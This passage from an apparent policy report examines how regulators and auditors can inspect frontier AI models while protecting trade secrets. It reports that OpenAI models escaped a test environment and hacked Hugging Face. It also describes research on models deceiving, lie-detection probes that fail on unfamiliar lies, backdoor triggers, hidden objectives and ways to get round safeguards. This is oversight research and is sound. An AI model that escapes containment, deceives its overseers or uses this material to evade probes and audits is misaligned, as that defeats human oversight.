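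The Takings Clause is less of a threat to the safety laws because they let developers redact trade secrets. Hattingh's exception would remove some of that protection. A state that adopted it would have to rely more on the public interest in preventing mass casualties. That interest is a stronger justification than helping consumers compare chatbots, but no court has tested it for AI.

### Objections to publication

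Some details could help attackers, such as a full account of how a developer detects requests about biological weapons. Hattingh's exception still lets developers redact information for public safety, cybersecurity or national security. But the challenge he describes is specifically to trade secrecy claims, so a company that could no longer claim a trade secret might relabel the same passage as a security risk. The attorney general would need the power to test, in private, every reason for a redaction.

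Another objection, made by xAI, is that consumers would find training-data summaries largely unintelligible. Hattingh replies that researchers and journalists can interpret them for everyone else. They might use information about data sources to assess whether the training data included questions from a safety test, which would make the model's score unreliable, or whether someone could have planted harmful material in the data. This is a good answer for a summary or a safety framework, but raw logs and internal messages are harder to interpret, and an outsider might need to question the staff who wrote them.

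Confidential review can also meet some of the public's needs without destroying a secret. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, opposes using trade secrets to block oversight of algorithms. But she notes in Brookings' *Trade secrets shouldn’t shield tech companies’ algorithms from oversight* that regulators can assess Coca-Cola's effects on health without publishing its recipe. Hattingh agrees that disclosure to regulators might satisfy part of the public interest in training data.

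A company that had invented a better safety test would lose the most from publication. Under Hattingh's exception, it would have to publish the method if the public couldn't judge the risk without it. Rivals could then use the method to test their own models better, which would benefit the public, but companies might invest less in developing new tests. A state could reduce that risk by paying for the method. It could also ask first for evidence of how well the test works, and require publication of the method only if that evidence was not enough. Either way, an official would have to read the secret before deciding whether the public needed it.

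## The case for giving access to public bodies

Supporters of this approach would give access to regulators, or to experts whom regulators appoint, because neither depends on the developer for future work. A private auditor sees only what its contract allows, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign. A public authority can have a legal right to the same material and can fine a company that withholds it. Its duty of confidence can also come from statute, so protection doesn't depend on someone marking a document confidential or confirming in writing that a call was.

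*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine other auditing regimes for guidance, including those for aircraft, radio devices and medical software. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

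Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could examine company governance and security, and run black-box tests, under public oversight. Their comparison of industries shows who audits each one but doesn't measure whose audits are better.

### What the EU AI Act lets officials see

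The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials a right of access. Its 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

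Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An official who wanted to know what OpenAI's own tests had missed could now demand the records if they were needed to assess whether the company had complied with the act.

Two other kinds of body have access to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in products. Market surveillance authorities are national regulators that police products already on sale. Notified bodies are certifiers, usually private companies, that a member state designates to assess some systems before sale.

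| Who has access | What they can see first | What they can see later, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, or independent experts the Commission appoints (Articles 91 and 92) | Documents about a general-purpose model | The model itself and source code, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Market surveillance authorities (Article 74) | Documents, and the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system | Source code, if they need it to assess conformity and other checks are exhausted or insufficient |
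| Notified bodies (Annex VII) | The same documents and data | The trained model and its parameters, if they need them to assess conformity and every other reasonable check has proved insufficient |

Each body starts with less sensitive material and has to give reasons before it sees more, which is roughly the order developers would want. But a company whose documents are in order may never have to give access to its model. Article 92 mentions access through a software interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it doesn't name model weights, so a developer could dispute a request to inspect them. The act also doesn't provide for routine government testing of general-purpose models before release.

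Article 78 requires everyone who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets, including source code, with exceptions such as whistleblowing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. Monsanto had no such explicit promise of confidentiality for its earliest pesticide data. Deleting the data limits what a thief could take, but it could also prevent a later investigator from checking what the first one saw.

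In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the rules for model developers and national authorities still rely on Article 78 to protect what companies hand over. But the amendments gave the AI Office in Brussels exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A developer with a popular chatbot will therefore usually deal with one office instead of up to 27 national regulators, and fewer people will see its secrets.

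The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made these changes, also makes the Commission responsible for assessing such systems before sale when the law requires third-party assessment. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over them and sets conditions on the office's information requests and on-site inspections. The office may not use another general power to avoid those conditions. Officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the EU's platform law, or information obtained under the platform law to enforce the AI Act, only if the company agrees.

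The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, nobody will know how often a regulator can show that it needs source code.

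### Notified bodies and the medicines model

Notified bodies have some of the same problems as private auditors. A company can generally choose its own notified body and pays for the assessment, although the state has checked the body's competence and independence. Notified bodies also have a small role. Among the stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, the law currently involves them only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. For the other uses, companies assess their own systems.

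*Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (Spina Alì and Yu, 2021) criticised this system while the act was still a draft. Its main objection was that only authorities and certifiers would see the documents, even though independent researchers had found some of the worst faults in AI systems. Researchers had discovered, for example, that some systems for detecting pedestrians were worse at recognising people with darker skin, and that an algorithm for managing health care discriminated by race. The draft also treated everything a company submitted as confidential, including material that wasn't secret. The final act kept confidentiality as the default.

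Spina Alì and Yu proposed borrowing the rules of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which publishes much of the clinical evidence that drug companies submit. Anyone who registers can read the documents on screen, and people who prove their identity can download them. The agency doesn't assume that clinical trials are confidential, so a company that wants particular passages withheld has to object to their release. For AI, Spina Alì and Yu would let reviewers test random samples of a dataset, delay release by perhaps a year, and require confidentiality agreements backed by deposits or penalties.

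These precautions would suit some secrets better than others. A random sample could reveal bias without exposing the whole dataset, but it might also reveal a source that xAI wants to hide. Blocking downloads wouldn't protect the premise of a safety test, because a reader could remember it. Drug companies also have a protection that AI developers lack. For some years, most countries stop rivals from relying on a company's trial data to get their own product approved, much as Congress did for Monsanto's newer pesticide data. Publication therefore harms a drug company less.

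### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, comes closer to what Spina Alì and Yu wanted. Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides who qualifies. The researcher must:

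- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the work
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- explain why they need the data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children, or how well the platform reduces them
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It can't simply refuse, and has to propose either another way to provide the data, such as letting the researcher analyse it in a secure environment without taking a copy, or different data that would answer the question. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

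This procedure addresses a complaint about both private audits and state disclosure laws, because the company neither chooses the outsider nor makes the final decision on what is secret. It would also give access to academics who could never afford accreditation as auditors. Its weakness for AI oversight is that the law covers platforms and search engines, so a developer's tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons would usually fall outside it unless they concerned a designated service.

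### Dun & Bradstreet and disputed secrets

A February 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice shows another way to take the decision away from the company. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more.

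The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, but that the explanation didn't have to include the algorithm itself. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret.

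The case concerned one person's right to her own data, so it gives a safety auditor no right to inspect a model. But it provides a sensible procedure for disputes over redactions. An official can read the redacted passage, test the company's reasons and release only part of it. Hattingh wants American attorneys general to do something similar.

### Confidentiality without a right of access in the United States and Britain

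American law protects secrets that the government holds, but the government's main AI testing body depends on developers to offer access. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's AI institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the center evaluate their models before release, under terms that the Trump administration had renegotiated from earlier deals. At the time, xAI was fighting California over a public summary of its training data, so even a company that guards its secrets closely may accept a government tester.

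A developer can leave such an agreement or offer less access next time, so the testers, like private evaluators, have some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Their advantage over the AI Office is that they can examine a model while the developer can still delay its release.

The federal Trade Secrets Act provides most of the criminal deterrent. A federal employee who breaks it loses their job and can face a fine and up to a year in prison. The act mainly covers officers and employees, so the center would need separate contracts with most outside experts. Monsanto relied on the act unsuccessfully for its pre-1972 data. Because another law can still authorise disclosure, a developer that wants a firmer promise of confidentiality should get it in the testing agreement.

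The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside government. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court ended that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The case began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received through food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, but did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

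A developer that guards its test records and gets a written assurance should meet this standard easily. An agency planning to release business information would also normally notify the company first, and the company could sue to stop the release. Exemption 4 less clearly covers results that the government produces itself, because a score from the center's own test may not be information "obtained from a person" outside government, although a report that repeats the developer's method could be. The agreement should therefore specify who may release such results.

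Britain's AI Security Institute also works without a statutory right to inspect models. It is part of a government department and negotiates access with each company. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute unusually deep access to test its safeguards against biological misuse. It said this included versions of models that would not refuse requests, unreleased safeguards and the chain of thought of its safety monitors. A company will evidently show a trusted public body far more than it shows customers, but OpenAI chose to cooperate, so we can't infer from its example what a reluctant developer would allow.

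### Whether public bodies have enough staff

A right to inspect a model is of little use to a public body if its staff cannot interpret what they find. Stan reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that large jurisdictions could need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, as they do in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

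The American center has a still smaller budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That budget, which must also fund research and standards, would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate.

An understaffed regulator may have to rely on the company it regulates. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees. Public involvement can therefore mean little in practice, even in aviation, which Stein and colleagues give as an example of a field where it is heavy.

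Appointed experts would help, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to use them. But they would have to be independent of AI companies, and such people are scarce. Stein and colleagues suggest that the authority appoint an auditor from a pool of private firms, with funding from both the public budget and industry fees. Developers would then help pay for audits without choosing the auditor, which would remove the main fault that Raji and colleagues found in private auditing. The authority would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

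### Leaks and requests for documents

Public bodies can lose secrets as well. In December 2020 hackers broke into the EMA, the regulator that Spina Alì and Yu chose as their model, and obtained documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online. Statutory penalties discourage officials from leaking, but they don't stop foreign hackers.

A government body that tests models from every major developer is a particularly attractive target. Working on the developer's premises would reduce the danger, as it would for a private evaluator. It would also limit what people could obtain under freedom-of-information laws, since an agency generally can't release a document it doesn't hold.

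Those requests could be a greater risk in Europe than in the United States. Citizens and residents have a right to documents held by EU institutions, and an institution can override a company's commercial interests if there is a stronger public interest in release. In 2020 the Court of Justice let the EMA release a clinical report despite the objections of its owner, PTC Therapeutics, because the company hadn't explained specifically how the release would harm it. Article 78 should give AI developers a better argument than PTC had, but marking every page "confidential" may not be enough to prevent release. British law has an absolute exemption for information that someone gave the government in confidence, if they could sue for breach of confidence over its release.

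Strong exemptions also protect the agency from scrutiny. If it missed a dangerous ability or dropped an inquiry under pressure, the records showing this may be full of the developer's confidential information. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the agency to publish its conclusions and the main limits on its access, but not the trade secrets.

### Political control

The American center's independence came into question in the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration had by then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national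 cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. One director had lasted only days in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute was filling in. The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

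Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Neither news report gives an example of a changed finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice one because the center no longer publishes the reports where it would appear.

Developers also have reasons to worry. The Trade Secrets Act punishes unauthorised disclosure, but passing a test result to a senior official for government business may well be authorised. The White House also negotiates with these companies over safety commitments and can influence which of them win federal contracts. An official who knew that one developer's unreleased model was weaker than its rivals' could use that knowledge without leaking it. A contract with a private auditor can forbid such uses,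 and the EU's rule against reusing information between its AI and platform laws is a modest statutory version of this restriction.

A statute could also give the center's director a fixed term, restrict the use of company information to safety assessment and set a deadline for publishing each evaluation. The European and British bodies would benefit from similar protection. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade and promotes European industry, and Britain's institute answers to ministers who want AI companies to invest in the country. Either could assess a developer too leniently because its political leaders want the developer to succeed.

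## How much confidential access a sound assessment needs

Developers, auditors, campaigners and regulators disagree partly about how much an outsider has to see to reach a sound conclusion, which is a factual question. If an evaluator can learn enough by asking a model questions, the developer can keep most of its trade secrets, including its weights and internal records, inside the company. Otherwise, someone outside has to see more than the model's answers.

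In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested experimentally how much access an audit needs. They point out that auditors also need data and computing power, and that plenty of one of the three may make up for a shortage of another.

### Access, data and computing power

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. The hidden layers, which sit between the input and the output, each produce numbers that a technically skilled auditor can analyse. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answer. The next level added a score or word probabilities, which indicate the model's confidence. Further levels added the hidden layer nearest the output, then layers progressively closer to the input.

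Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the auditor could use. Computing power meant the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network. The probe learns from labelled examples, such as replies researchers have marked as honest or false, and then classifies new cases.

The researchers trained probes for every combination of access, data and size, and recorded how well each one performed. They then drew level curves connecting the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, an auditor could accept either.

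### Fairness audits

One of the three audit tasks was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, measured by the difference between its average predictions for the two (the demographic parity gap). A lending model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a gap of 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models with gaps of various sizes. Each probe estimated a model's gap using 4 to 100 queries. They scored the probes by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true gap. For example, an auditor who put the lending model's gap at 0.12 would be off by 0.03.

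Access to the models' internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

The gap is a difference in the model's answers between the two groups, so an auditor can measure it directly by collecting enough answers. If the auditor divides *n* queries equally between the groups and compares their averages, and each group gets a "yes" about half the time, the estimate will typically be off by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. A competitor would learn very little from 10,000 yes-or-no answers about how the developer built the model.

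### Catching a substituted answer

In the second task, the auditor asks about one case, but the developer secretly runs the model on a different case and reports that result instead. A lender could do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models for this test and chose each substitute case so that the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence, and the case otherwise resembled the original.

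They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50, and a perfect detector gives 1.

Probes that saw only the models' predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, seeing the score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. For the other probes, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but probe size hardly mattered.

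The access the auditor needed also depended on how well the developer cheated. In a variation on the test, the researchers swapped in the most similar case that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, and a probe with access to the score detected nearly all of them.

Goyal and colleagues didn't test a simpler defence. If the model is already on sale, an auditor could open an ordinary customer account and compare the answers it gets there with the ones the developer supplies. That wouldn't help before release, when the developer controls the only copy.

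### Detecting lies

The third task used four large language models with published weights and between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. For example, when asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, a model instructed to deceive replied that it was a kind of Kyrgyz cuisine. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right.

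The hidden layer nearest the output added the most to the AUROC, 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over repeated runs.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, with word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer as well | 3,000 transcripts, with one hidden layer as well |
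|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). An auditor with both did best (0.98). But most of the gap between the first two comes from Qwen. For Gemma they were practically equal, and for Mistral the auditor with more transcripts did better. A rule based on the average would give the auditor of one model more access than necessary and the auditor of another too little.

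The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With all the data and the deepest access, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and only 0.67 on the others. In one test of an unfamiliar kind, a model picked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they became too specialised.

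The hidden instructions may have made the familiar lies too easy to detect. The probe did not receive the instructions, but the model had processed them, so the model's hidden layers could contain traces of an order to deceive. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly have learned to recognise those traces. A model that deceives its developer for its own reasons would contain no traces of such an order.

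### How far the results apply

The fairness and manipulation tests used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data. Their results agree with common sense, but the exact figures may not apply to a commercial language model. The lie-detection test used four real language models, but all had published weights and were well behind the best models of late 2026. None of the tests involved a real auditor, a real dispute over access, or a dangerous ability such as designing a weapon.

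The researchers ran each combination 64 times, and their contour plots show only the best run. A real auditor gets one attempt and will usually do worse than the plots show. The lie-detection figures in the table are averages over all the runs, so they don't have this problem.

"Computing power" was also defined narrowly in these tests, as the size of the probe, which never exceeded about 200,000 parameters. An evaluator of an advanced model may use far more computing power to run the model itself, for example by letting it attempt a long task hundreds of times. The finding that computing power helped little with lies can't be extended to that kind of work.

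The figures show what an auditor can achieve with a given level of access, but a better method might achieve more.

### What a trade would mean in negotiations

Auditors and developers usually negotiate only over how much access to allow, but they have more room to agree if one resource can replace another. A developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals for a fairness audit could offer a very large number of queries instead, and the auditor would lose little. In the lie-detection test on Gemma, one hidden layer helped about as much as 2,900 extra transcripts, so either would have been a reasonable offer.

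Other trades would be bad for the auditor. For example, a million extra predictions, offered in place of a score or a hidden layer, would not help an auditor looking for well-disguised substitutions. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. A contract could do the same, starting with the question the auditor has to answer.

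Each resource also exposes different secrets. More queries make it easier to copy the model through distillation. Word probabilities can reveal the model's size and parts of its design. Activity from a single hidden layer may be safer to share than either, if the auditor analyses it on the developer's computers and takes away only the result. A developer worried about copying might prefer to allow fewer queries but give deeper access with each one.

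Someone first has to work out the rate of exchange, which requires full access to a model and many examples with known answers. The developer could do it, but it would have an interest in finding that little access is enough. Researchers can use models with published weights, but the differences between Mistral and Qwen show that applying the result to another model would be unreliable. A public testing body with deep access to several companies' models would be better placed.

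*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Even a good estimate of how much access an assessment needs therefore won't help an auditor who can't insist on that access.

### The black-box debate

The argument over access predates these measurements. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The same year, Cen, who co-authored the new experiment, and Alur called black-box access a necessary minimum. Both claims can be true. The fairness results show that black-box access can be enough for some audits, while the manipulation results support Casper and colleagues' argument.

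In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave several teams a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team with only ordinary query access failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Training data might well be more useful if it contains the material from which the model learned its objective, and it is also what xAI most wants to keep secret.

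Other evidence is less clear-cut. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison of deception detectors in which those using a model's internals performed only slightly better than the others. Deeper access seems most valuable when the outputs don't contain the answer assessors need, or when someone has deliberately disguised it.

### Three proposed levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (January 2026), tries to turn this debate into practical categories. It combines access to the model, information about it and the time available for testing into three Access Levels (ALs). These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for whole audits.

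| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the model** | Queries before release, chain of thought, earlier versions from training, versions without safeguards | Also word probabilities, retraining on custom data, control over how the model selects words, safety-filter responses | Also full internal activity, custom training methods, direct testing of safety filters |
| **Information** | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safety filters work | Also detailed test methods and technical settings | Also the make-up of the datasets, full internal test reports, rules on employee access |
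| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| **Possible use** | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant increase in abilities | A very large increase, when the release decision depends on the results |

Time can matter as much as access. A developer could give an evaluator excellent access and still learn little from the results if the evaluator had no time to use it. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In that time they could run existing tests and find obvious problems, but would struggle to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

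Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already feasible for the leading companies. AL3 is more experimental, and when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model. Even at AL3, the weights could stay on the developer's servers.

The paper bases its access levels on earlier research, public reports and discussions with experts. It doesn't measure how many additional dangerous abilities an evaluator would find at AL3 compared with AL1. Casper is one of its authors, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument.

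It also appears to contradict Goyal and colleagues, because it says that different aspects of access can't generally replace each other. Its main example is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. An evaluator could ask millions of questions without finding the trigger, and knowing what was in the training data might not help. But the paper also says that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, since word probabilities let an evaluator get precise results from fewer attempts. The disagreement is therefore fairly small. Extra queries are a good way to measure an average but a poor way to find rare or hidden behaviour, which is where many of the most serious risks lie.

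### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU has put some of these ideas into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to test these models internally and to have independent outside evaluators test them too.

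Under the code, the evaluators must receive "adequate access". Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, raw scores, chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power and engineering help, and enough time, with 20 working days given as suitable for most tests. The code covers everything that Goyal and colleagues varied, but it doesn't specify how much of each an evaluator needs.

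The word "appropriate" leaves a lot of room for argument. The code defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3. That is their interpretation, and a developer could reasonably offer a different one. The developer could also cite the code's instruction to consider the security risks of deeper access.

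A developer doesn't need outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, companies might use this second exception often. Brundage and colleagues also noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

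A developer can't refuse outside testing altogether on the ground that it has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators must protect confidential information and have suitable security, and the developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. The developer must also tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave the evaluators. Over time, the office could compare these reports to see which developers were giving evaluators too little access or too few resources.

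### What access to a model cannot show

Even complete access to a model leaves out much of what an auditor has to judge. The weights result from thousands of decisions but don't show who made those decisions or why. An auditor who finds that a model contains little information about dangerous viruses can't tell from the model alone whether the company deliberately removed the subject from its training data or was lucky. If it was luck, the company's next model may be more dangerous.

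After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation, which METR published. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance and that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved. Querying the model might have shown whether it would behave that way again. Investigators would have needed logs, messages and interviews with staff to find out what it had done and whether anyone had missed a warning.

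The Code of Practice requires developers to keep many of these records. They must assign responsibility for managing risks, investigate the causes of serious incidents, keep the evidence for at least five years and record important safety decisions. The AI Office can ask for the record of those decisions, but outside evaluators have no similar right. An evaluator could therefore have excellent access to the model and never learn that a manager had overruled the safety team.

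One way to close this gap is to put evaluators inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to "embedding" independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). If those privileges extend to documents and meetings, the evaluators could investigate decisions as well as models. But only a few people could have such access, and they might come to see things as the company does. Goyal and colleagues contrast these embedded evaluators with outside auditors, who would be more numerous and more independent but would see less.

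No one has yet measured how much documents and interviews improve an audit. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could include internal documents and logs, but while they were able to create thousands of small models, it would be difficult to create many companies with known failures. The size of the improvement matters to developers because these documents contain many of the secrets that a rival could use most easily, such as data sources, research plans and the ideas behind safety tests.

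## Technical ways to check a claim without handing over the secret

Developers often refuse to give outsiders deep access because they don't trust them to keep secrets safe. Engineers have tried to reduce the need for that trust. The simplest controls let an auditor see a secret but make it hard to take away. More ambitious ones let an auditor test a model or check a calculation without seeing the secret.

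### Supervised rooms and company computers

An auditor using a supervised reading room works at the developer's office, on a developer-owned computer with no internet connection and no way to attach a drive. Software logs every file the auditor opens and every query they run, and someone checks their notes for secrets before the notes leave the building. These precautions would also count towards the reasonable measures that trade secret law requires.

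None of this stops an auditor from remembering an idea. The log can also show a developer which questions to prepare for, such as when an auditor returns several times to one incident. An independent person could keep the log and check the notes instead of the developer.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) described on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible at the time. The six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices in 2026 suggests that at least short visits are now possible.

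An auditor can check some claims without seeing the files. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined, which builds privacy software, demonstrated how outside evaluators could query a non-public training dataset without seeing the data. An auditor could use this method to ask how many questions from a published safety test appear in the dataset, and receive only the number.

### The RUSI taskforce's framework

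The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match controls to particular risks. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project.

They rate how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. The table shows the risks they rate as high for five kinds of access, and some of the controls they propose.

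| What the evaluator can do | Risks rated high | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Getting round its safeguards | A time limit on testing; an agreed procedure for reporting weaknesses |
| Read its internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | Enclaves; computers that block exports; session logs |
| Change its internals | Tampering; removal of safeguards; harmful use; access that continues after the audit | Isolated retraining; login details that expire automatically |
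| See training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure | Access only to what the task requires; review of queries |
| See test data and results | Accidental exposure | Secure facilities; security training |

Under the framework, developers provide the technical controls and share responsibility with evaluators for most of the procedures and contract terms. Many of the controls are ordinary computer security, which is sensible because simple mistakes can do serious harm. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

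The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model the riskiest kind of access, yet their list of controls has no separate entry for tampering. They use Charnock and colleagues' three access levels but put the raw chain of thought in the second level instead of the first. The framework covers models, data and computers, but not board minutes or interviews.

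### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. It lets a developer and an evaluator use each other's secrets in a calculation without seeing them:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's digital signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The computer's owner can't read it.
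3. The chip calculates a hash of the enclave's software and signs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed to run. This check is called attestation.
5. The developer sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted tests.
6. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the agreed results. It then shuts down and destroys the key.

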